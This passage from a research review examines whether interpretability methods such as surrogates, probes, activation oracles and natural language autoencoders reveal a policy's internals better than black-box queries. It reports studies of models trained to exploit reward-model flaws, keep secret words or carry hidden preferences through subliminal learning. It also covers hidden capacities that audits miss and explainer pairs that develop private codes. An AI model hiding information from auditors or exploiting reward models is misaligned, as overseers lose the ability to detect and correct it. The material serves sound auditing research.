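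Where distillation had a clear effect, students picked up the teacher's mistakes more than its correct answers. For the teacher trained on altered images, agreement on its wrong answers rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than agreement on its right ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety problem, since a student may inherit harmful errors. For someone who wants to understand the teacher, the shared errors are the best evidence of copying, because a student can learn correct answers from the task. Part of the imbalance may arise because models already agree on most correct answers, so agreement on those has less room to rise.

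A student model can take on features of its teacher that the student's accuracy doesn't reveal. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), images designed to fool the teacher fooled its students more often than they fooled a network trained alone, although the students were no more accurate than that network. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report what a student loses in distillation, rather than treat its score as sufficient evidence of success.

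### Same outputs, different networks

Even perfect agreement on every input wouldn't show that two policies compute their actions in the same way. Suppose one network's score for turning left is simply its input, $x$. Another has two hidden units and computes

$$\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$$

This also equals $x$ for every input. But if someone disables the second hidden unit, the second network's score becomes zero for all negative inputs. Nobody could have predicted this just by querying the intact networks.

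Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, cite findings that small networks trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, learn qualitatively different algorithms. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to transfer the algorithm itself by training a student network to match parts of the teacher's internal computation as well as its outputs. These students outperformed students trained on outputs alone, which suggests that outputs don't fully reveal the mechanism, although better performance doesn't necessarily mean that a student predicts the teacher better.

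The clearest evidence of a hidden capacity comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove abilities from language models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting as the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages. Both students matched it almost exactly.

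Next they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once been bilingual relearned the language quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division. So two students with nearly identical behaviour differed greatly in how quickly they learned the missing ability. The match in behaviour was very close but not perfect, so a trace of the difference may have remained in the outputs, and the language models had only 100 million parameters.

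This result shows that auditing a policy through a surrogate can miss a hidden ability. A surrogate trained from random weights on the formerly bilingual model's outputs would reproduce its behaviour but not its hidden ability, so an auditor who tested the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model had lost that ability.

A policy's outputs can also contain information about it that a reader would not notice. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model can pass on a preference through apparently unrelated data, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to owls and train a student model on the rest. They also train a control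 student on numbers from a model without the instruction. Subliminal learning has occurred if the first student takes on the teacher's preference.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, though it can also occur between different models when the queries cover many subjects. Stanton and colleagues likewise found that a student matched its teacher only if it started close to the teacher's final weights. But starting a surrogate there requires access to the original model's weights, so the method is no longer purely black-box.

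### Simplified internals can mislead too

A natural response is to look inside the policy. Its full set of weights determines what it will do on every input, but nobody can read millions of them, so researchers simplify them. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original.

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to complete strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. A transformer selects which earlier symbols to draw on by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys, which here had 32 numbers each. The researchers recorded these lists on 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most, a common first step towards a readable explanation. They then ran the model with the shortened lists.

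With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A version with eight directions failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

Another simplification made the model use only the highest-scoring symbol. This simplified model matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. So a simplified model can make a policy look either less or more capable than it is.

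The problem also appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages than on Java. The largest drop came from simplifying one component that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. With that component simplified, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable drop, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

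One cause may be the choice of data. The main directions come from activations on particular inputs, so they may leave out something the model uses only on other inputs. Friedman and colleagues think including unfamiliar inputs would help in some cases. But a feature can also be essential while accounting for little of the variation in activations. In a demonstration in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network could still identify an easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept two directions, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

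An explanation based on a policy's internals can therefore fail like a surrogate fitted to a narrow set of records, matching the policy where the researcher checked it but diverging elsewhere. Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the problem in large language models is unclear.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest at the wall that ends each level, and the coin had no significant effect on them. Someone who used the critic to explain the agent would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But the agent had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

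### Can wider querying close the gap?

Defenders of surrogates have a good reply to much of this evidence. The brake-light and CoinRun errors come from records that cover too few situations, and an investigator who can query the policy can test more. They can switch on the brake light or move the coin, and in each case that one test shows which of the two rules the policy follows. Langosco and colleagues used the coin test to discover what their agent had learned, without looking inside the network.

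The defender can also choose queries efficiently by training several surrogates on the same records, finding the states where the surrogates disagree most, and querying the policy there. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten queries are enough to choose among about 1,000. Even without new queries, strong disagreement in a state means that the records don't determine what the policy will do there. Agreement is less informative, because all the surrogates may share a bias.

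De Haan and colleagues built a version of this method. They trained one network to act as many surrogates, each allowed to use a different subset of the $n$ features, which gives $2^n$ possibilities. Writing $\pi_G$ for the surrogate that uses subset $G$ and $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ for the average of them all, they scored each state by

$$D(s)=\mathbb E_G\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_G(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(s)\big)\big]$$

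and queried the original policy in the states with the highest scores. On Mountain Car and Hopper, this identified the features that the policy really used. It also needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on Mountain Car and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards.

The method didn't work on the Atari games. It also needs separate, meaningful features to choose from. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled Mountain Car's inputs so that each number mixed several features, the reward after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that the number of subsets grows exponentially and that the method needs access to the environment.

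An alternative from de Haan and colleagues needs no queries to the policy. It runs the surrogates in the environment and keeps the one that earns the most reward. This worked better on most tasks, including the Atari games, but it assumes that the original policy also earns a high reward. In CoinRun with the coin moved, it would select a surrogate that collects the coin, which the agent doesn't do. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses neither queries nor rewards. Its method varies the starting state to find misleading features, and was tested on two simple control tasks.

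Wider querying can therefore reveal different actions in new states, and with them the input features that influence the policy, if the investigator can construct the right states and make enough queries. The number of queries needed depends mainly on how many policies are plausible. If the robot could have learned any policy at all, each query would reveal the action in only one state, and the investigator would have to query all 592. Rare behaviour also takes many queries to find. If a policy departs from its usual behaviour on a fraction $p$ of inputs, an investigator who samples at random needs about $3/p$ queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about three million for a one-in-a-million exception. Querying states where the surrogates disagree won't help if none of them has learned the exception.

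A surrogate may also fail to fit the extra data. When Stanton and colleagues varied the training images heavily, one student agreed with its teacher on only 60% of the images it was trained to match, although the variety improved agreement on test images. An investigator could still consult the raw answers directly.

Queries cannot distinguish policies that act alike on every input, so testing whether an explainer detects internal differences requires policies that behave alike and whose internals the experimenter already knows. Queries can reveal a hidden capacity only if some input brings it out. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the two students responded to Korean text in nearly the same way, and the difference between them became obvious only with further training. To find such a capacity, an investigator has to retrain a copy of the policy itself, which requires its weights or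 a service that allows fine-tuning.

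## When does an explainer's advantage come from its own training?

An explainer may beat a surrogate because of its own training, not because it can read the policy's internals. For example, it could correctly predict the robot's move north in four ways that reveal nothing about how the robot's network selects a move, and each requires a different control.

| What the explainer does | Example | Control |
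|---|---|---|
| Solves the task itself | It works out the shortest route | Give it the state without the activations |
| Reconstructs the input | It recovers the board from the activations, then works out the route | Reconstruct the input from the activations and give it to a model that never sees them |
| Draws on prior knowledge | It already knows that robots seek chargers | Use facts that only the policy has learned, or activations from a policy that lacks them |
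| Fits any network | It memorises an answer for each pattern of activations | Train it on random labels, or on an untrained network |

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues ran several of these controls on verbalizers. Their main test used six sets of facts from earlier work on them, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The target model reads a text that mentions the country or athlete, and the verbalizer, a second language model, gets the resulting activations and a question.

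The control was an ordinary copy of the same language model, which received the text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3, this text-only model and a verbalizer trained with Latent Interpretation Tuning both averaged 64% correct. On Ministral, another model with 8 billion parameters, the text-only model averaged 68% and the trained verbalizer 61%. Patchscopes, which needs no training, averaged 38% on Llama 3 and 27% on Ministral, even though it produced one answer per layer and got credit if any of them was right.

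If the activations had supplied useful extra information, the trained verbalizer should have performed better. The result counts against the test more than against verbalizers, because a question about the currency of the United States can be answered without information found only in the target model.

A verbalizer doesn't see the text, so Li and colleagues also checked whether it could recover the text from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Llama 3.

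| Question | Verbalizer, layer 15 | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 78 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 30 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 68 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 83 | 76 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 66 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 42 | 43 | 42 |

The reconstructed text was as useful as the original, so the activations preserve nearly all the information in the text needed to answer these questions. A verbalizer could therefore score well by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, although the experiment doesn't show that verbalizers do this.

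Li and colleagues write that reconstruction always outperforms verbalization when both use a single layer, but in their figures the verbalizer leads by 7 to 10 points on the two athlete questions. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, which required an answer to appear within the first 20 tokens and so penalised the wordier models that answered from text.

### Facts about people who don't exist

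Li and colleagues created PersonaQA to test for knowledge that only the target had. They wrote biographies of invented people and fine-tuned Llama 3 on them. Each person had six attributes, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. The verbalizers had never seen the biographies. The test has three versions.

In the original version, the attributes suit the names, so a Brazilian-sounding name might be paired with Brazil. The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, but this may only partly reflect successful reading, because the text-only model scored 36% by guessing from the name. Long answers may also have lowered the text-only model's score.

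In the shuffled version, Li and colleagues reassigned the attributes at random, so names no longer helped predict them. The trained verbalizer's accuracy fell to between 0% and 8%. When it read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes reached 24% on sports and 27% on board games, which they attribute to its many guesses from a small set of likely answers.

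The third version uses made-up names and attributes. Both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned them. Part of this failure may come from difficulty naming the attributes rather than reading them, because a verbalizer would have had to produce an invented word it had never seen.

Li and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer on invented biographies as well, using 200 people and at most ten options per attribute. The trained verbalizer averaged 24% across the six attributes when it read activations from a target that had also learned about these people. It averaged 27% when it read activations from an ordinary Llama 3, which knew nothing about them. Lucky guesses account for some of this, but the verbalizer also seems to have recognised the names and answered from its own memory. The 24% is therefore not evidence that shared vocabulary let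 the verbalizer read the target's knowledge.

### Recovering a secret word

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report more success in *Activation Oracles*. An Activation Oracle is a verbalizer trained on about a million examples from a much wider range of tasks. These tasks include answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the activations it receives. They trained each oracle only on activations from an original model, then applied it unchanged to fine-tuned copies of that model.

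In one test, each of 20 copies of a model had learned to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also recreated the shuffled biographies. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference there.

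Neither the prompt nor the oracle's own training contained these facts, so a text-only model could only have guessed. This is good evidence that a verbalizer can convey something a target model learned in fine-tuning, but it isn't evidence that the information was privileged. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models open-ended questions about the invented people, the models answered more than 80% correctly. The best black-box method also beat the oracle on one of their three tests of models that keep secrets.

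Several differences between the tests could explain why Karvonen and colleagues found a signal where Li and colleagues found almost none. The answers in the recreated biographies were ordinary words, such as "pizza" and "mancala", so the oracle could name them. The oracle also had more varied training. In Taboo, the target's fine-tuning centred on one secret, which may make the secret unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject of the fine-tuning from the activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The Taboo models' training data was 90% ordinary chat to reduce this effect, but an ordinary model's knowledge may still be harder to read than the Taboo secret.

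An oracle's training can also stop it from reporting information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that kept a secret word. In their clearest case, an oracle named the secret word of the model it was trained on only 35% of the time. An oracle trained on the original model named it 94% of the time, and oracles trained on models with other secrets named it 71% of the time. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to report it. Perhaps the word was present in all of that oracle's training examples, so reporting it never helped distinguish one answer from another. An oracle's failure to report information therefore doesn't show that the target model lacks it.

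### The same words with different activations

More than half of an Activation Oracle's training examples ask it to predict nearby words, which is good practice for reconstructing text. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) use "text inversion" to mean answering questions by reconstructing text, and they designed tests in which it wouldn't help.

In one test, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters worked on problems that either included all the necessary information or left some out. The test used 54 short phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning in both cases. The words were identical, but the model's activations should have reflected the different problems. For 53 of the phrases, the oracle gave the same answer in both cases, and it never identified the missing information.

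They also asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, but a language model that read only the preceding text could have given about half of those. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases to change why the model would backtrack, without changing the words at the tested position. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before that position.

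The oracle's own knowledge caused a separate problem when Jakkli and colleagues asked whether Qwen was hiding information about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle came from the same Qwen model, so it had learned the same facts. On some prompts it revealed more with no activations than with real ones, apparently because its training as an oracle had weakened the censorship. The conference version of this work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends testing every oracle without activations.

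Text inversion can't easily explain one result from the same work. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" signal to the model's activations, the text it wrote hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model reading only that text did not.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix the training. They wrote new questions about what a model would do later in its reasoning, chosen so that the earlier text wouldn't give the answer away, and they gave the oracle activations from several layers. The average score on AObench, their collection of tests, rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They report a significant improvement on the AObench test that gives the oracle identical words from different contexts.

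They also argue that the scoring caused some of the poor results. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "no" to every question. On a test for sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to please the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%. But it tended to give "yes" a higher score when "yes" was correct. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.83. This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who found an AUC of 0.60 on their own sycophancy test. Their test had only 20 prompts and used a larger model, so the results aren't directly comparable.

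Even the improved oracles may not be more informative than simpler methods. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for particular tasks, the oracles matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. Early in the project, they also trained a model on the same tasks, giving it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They mention this in a footnote and don't consider it strong evidence.

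Such a text-only model, like the baseline used by Li and colleagues, is a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations as it reads. If it matches the oracle, an investigator who has the text may not need the oracle, but the model could still be getting the answer from those activations. Repeating the test with an unrelated language model would help show whether the answer depends on them.

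Text inversion can also be useful on its own. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct short texts from a single activation, then had a separate model answer questions using only the reconstruction. On Llama 3.1, this scored 0.61 on questions about the text's main idea and details, against 0.42 for an Activation Oracle. An oracle should therefore have to beat a strong reconstruction, not just a model that sees a few nearby words, before we conclude that it goes beyond the input.

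### Can a description be useful and false?

A natural language autoencoder works without questions. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a verbalizer describes an activation in a few paragraphs, and a second language model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ its description, $R(z)$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the measure of success is

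$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nobody asks the verbalizer a question, so it gets no hint of the answer an investigator expects. However, the score rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation without being true. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can pick out a guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

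In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an activation's true description scored better on reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims, the true description scored better only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reversed individual claims in a released autoencoder's descriptions and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. This is a lower bound because the test misses some dependence. In small artificial tasks, the verbalizer and reconstructor also developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. Dingeto exposed these codes by substituting a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction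 fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes when they paraphrased descriptions, but a paraphrase of a false statement is still false and could preserve this kind of code.

Descriptions can be informative even when many of their claims are wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions from four released autoencoders, without the original texts. It answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the texts correctly, even though more than three-quarters of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the texts. For example, one text gave a singer's real name, but its description gave several wrong names. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders themselves,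 unsupported or contradicted claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate.

Comparing a description's claims with the text can't show whether the description contains privileged information. If a model has inferred something the text never mentions, a correct report of that inference will look as unsupported as an invention.

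Better evidence comes from claims that someone can check in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

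They also tested whether editing a description would change what the model did. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random signal. The behaviour was sensitive to small details of the set-up, but a text-only reader could not have produced this effect.

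A test closer to a real audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Its training data included an invented research paper about those flaws. Using the autoencoder, auditing agents, which were also language models, could identify the cause of the behaviour even without access to the training data.

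However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights contained the paper's contents before it read any activation. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activations also mattered. Giving the successful verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this more directly. If it still described known flaws in reward models, those descriptions would be coming from its own weights.

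### Random labels and random networks

A small probe contains no information about Tiananmen Square or Brazilian names, but it can still memorise its training labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising which one goes with each word.

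For the robot, we could give each charger position a random colour and train a probe to name the colour from the network's activations. A good score would show that the probe had recognised the position and memorised its colour, not that the robot's network represents colours. Hewitt and Liang measure how much better the probe does on the real task:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

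A probe that predicts the robot's distance from the charger with 95% accuracy and the random colours with 90% has a selectivity of only 5 points. A probe with scores of 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33 points, so it gives better evidence that the distance is easy to read from the activations. In the language model ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found that probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but were much more selective on the second. Which layer seems to represent parts of speech better therefore depends on whether we compare accuracy or selectivity.

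A related control is to keep the explainer and replace the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of trained image classifiers and checked whether the saliency maps changed. Some methods produced much the same maps as before, so those maps couldn't have been explaining what the classifier had learned. They looked convincing because they followed the shapes in the image, like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a classifier.

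Heap and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They used a language model to score how easy it was to describe each feature that a sparse autoencoder had found. The scores were similar for features from trained models and from models with random weights. Even an untrained model passes on information about its input text, and patterns in that text can produce features that are easy to describe. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned in training.

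An explanation can pass these checks and still be wrong. For example, a saliency map may change when the weights change but highlight the wrong part of the image.

### How an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Some researchers test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, and this test seems much harder to pass by accident. Suppose someone claims that the robot's network first works out whether the charger is higher up the board, then uses the answer, $V$, to choose a move. To test this, researchers run the network on two states, $A$ and $B$, with different values of $V$. They transfer the value from $B$ into the run on $A$ and check whether the robot's move changes as the algorithm predicts.

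The network has no unit labelled $V$, so the researcher needs a map that translates its activations into the algorithm's variables. Let $\phi$ be a reversible map in which one coordinate stands for $V$. The altered activation is

$$\tilde h=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_A)\ \text{with its } V \text{ coordinate taken from } \phi(h_B)\big)$$

The rest of the network then runs on $\tilde h$. If the outputs match the algorithm's predictions for all such exchanges, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

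*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any function, then under certain assumptions a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task. In outline, if each state produces a different activation, $\phi$ can identify the state from the activation and compute $V$ itself. After the exchange, $\phi^{-1}$ can output an activation that makes the rest of the network produce the required move. So when $\phi$ is unrestricted, passing the test doesn't show that the network represents $V$.

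The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs never produce the same activation in a layer, and that the activations in each layer can lead to every possible output. The network must also have enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps, and must produce the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes. These conditions aren't very demanding for a large network, though they can fail if a layer discards information about its input. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training would find it.

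Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained such maps. One experiment used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". With sufficiently flexible maps, they reached 100% agreement between an algorithm for this task and language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only linear maps. A linear map can't easily memorise thousands of unrelated cases, so if it passes the exchange test on new inputs, its success is probably due in part to the network. But this assumes that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. If it stores them differently, a linear map will miss them, and a more flexible map might find them or might fit variables that the network doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow.

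Verbalizers are extremely flexible maps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may find information a linear method would miss, but could also make inferences that go beyond the activation. Instead of using a simpler map, a researcher can restrict what the explainer has learned. The Taboo result doesn't depend on a simple map, because the oracle had never seen activations from the fine-tuned models or learned which word each was hiding. It could have guessed some of the words, but it couldn't have memorised them.

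## What do tests on game-playing agents show?

Game-playing agents are convenient for testing explanations because researchers know the rules, can record as many moves as they like, and can alter the network and see how it plays afterwards. One popular test game is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and playing well takes planning.

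### Predicting the next five moves

Chung and colleagues trained a network to predict a Sokoban agent's next five moves, with and without access to the agent's internal computations. They used four kinds of agent, two of which plan with a world model (a network that predicts what the game will look like after each action).

| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor sees of its internals |
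|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches simulated futures in a world model with a fixed search procedure | The simulated future that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Learns for itself how to use a world model | All its simulated futures and a summary of the search |
| DRC | Has no world model, but repeats its computation several times before each move | Activations after each repetition |
| IMPALA | Has no world model and doesn't repeat its computation | Activations from one late layer |

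Chung and colleagues trained the predictor on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested it on 10,000 others. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. In the baseline condition, the predictor received only the current state and the agent's current action. This baseline is effectively a behaviour-cloning surrogate.

With 50,000 recorded moves, the baseline predicted all five of MuZero's moves 40% of the time. Adding the plan raised this to 87%, and the gain for Thinker was similar. Scoring a prediction as correct only if all five moves are right makes the gap look larger than it would for single moves. If errors were independent, 40% on five moves would correspond to about 83% on each move, and 87% to about 97%. The plan doesn't always predict the moves because MuZero searches again before each one and may then choose a different route.

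MuZero's plan therefore contains usable information that the predictor couldn't extract from 50,000 recorded moves. But an investigator with only black-box access might still get that information. Sokoban has no randomness, and the agents in this experiment always took their most probable action, so anyone with a copy of the game could find all five moves with certainty by querying the policy, making the move it chose, and repeating. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect world model would make exact prediction possible, but they set this case aside as impractical in most settings.

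Chung and colleagues did test an approximate version on DRC and IMPALA. They trained a world model alongside each agent, ran the agent inside it for five steps, and gave the predictor the result. The predictor was more accurate than it was for MuZero and Thinker when given their plans. This method uses the policy's outputs and none of its activations, so it is a strong alternative to any explanation based on internals. However, they didn't try it on MuZero or Thinker, partly because those agents would need a world model that stayed accurate for ten steps instead of five. The 87% therefore can't be compared with a simulation result for the same agent, and some agents may be easier to predict than others.

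Simulation is less reliable when the world model is poor. Chung and colleagues made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with no action, or displaying the character up to one square from its true position. Accuracy on the five moves generally fell less with plans than with simulation. A plan can still indicate what an agent will do when the model behind it is wrong, but an agent running inside a bad simulation may meet situations it never saw in training, such as a box passing through a wall. They trained only one agent of each kind per setting for these tests.

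### What did the hidden activations add?

DRC and IMPALA don't produce a plan that anyone can read directly. Giving the predictor their activations as well as the state and action raised its accuracy on the five moves only moderately. Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain and don't choose between them. The activations may contain a plan, or they may describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. If the second is right, the predictor got better at Sokoban without learning anything about what this agent was going to do.

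Activations from a different agent that plays equally well could help show whether an agent's activations contain a plan or only a convenient description of the board. A description should be useful whichever agent it comes from, whereas a plan should be most useful for predicting the agent that made it.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. Plans improved these predictions for MuZero and Thinker, but activations didn't improve them for DRC or IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that these two agents ignored the blue square because it didn't affect their reward. Giving the predictor activations from more of IMPALA's layers raised its score slightly, probably because the earlier layers still recorded where the square was.

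This can't be the whole explanation, because the predictor's input included the blue square's position in the current state. If the activations had contained an easily readable route, the predictor could in principle have checked whether the route crossed the square. The experimenters also gave MuZero and Thinker some help by training their world models to reproduce every feature of the board, not only those relevant to the reward.

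### Finding a plan inside the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan in a DRC agent's activations. Each of the agent's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these numbers to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never.

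As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. The table gives F1 scores for the agent's second layer, with probes that used either a single square or the 3 × 3 block around it. For the answer "left", F1 combines the share of the probe's "left" answers that are right with the share of true "left" squares it finds. The scores are averaged over the five answers so that "never", the right answer for most squares, doesn't dominate.

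| Prediction | Area the probe uses | From activations | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3 × 3 block | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3 × 3 block | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The control makes it unlikely that the probes computed the routes themselves, but it is a poor substitute for a surrogate model. A probe given only one square of the board can detect a box on it but can't locate the targets, whereas the agent's activations for that square already reflect the rest of the board. Bush and colleagues could have trained a larger network on the whole board to predict the same directions, using the same 3,000 episodes as the probes, but they didn't. Their scores therefore show that the agent represents its future routes,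 but not that reading those routes from its activations works better than predicting them from its behaviour.

Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's move at each of the next ten steps from all of a layer's activations. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square ones but did only slightly better than probes given the board. The network apparently stores a map of routes rather than a list of moves. This may explain why DRC's activations helped Chung and colleagues only moderately, since a map with several routes doesn't show which one the agent will follow first. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network, the type used in the IMPALA agent, which Chung and colleagues had classed as non-planning. IMPALA's small gain might therefore also come partly from a plan.

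### Changing the plan

A network may contain information that it never uses, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the agent acts on the information the probe detects. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and watching how the agent behaves. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues steered a maze-solving agent by altering its activations.

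For the Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues used the probes' own weights. A linear probe has one list of weights for each answer. If $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 activations for a square and $w_k$ is the probe's list for answer $k$, the edit is

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

This should make the network treat $k$ as the answer for that square. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. They then added "never" to the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The controls used random lists of about the same size.

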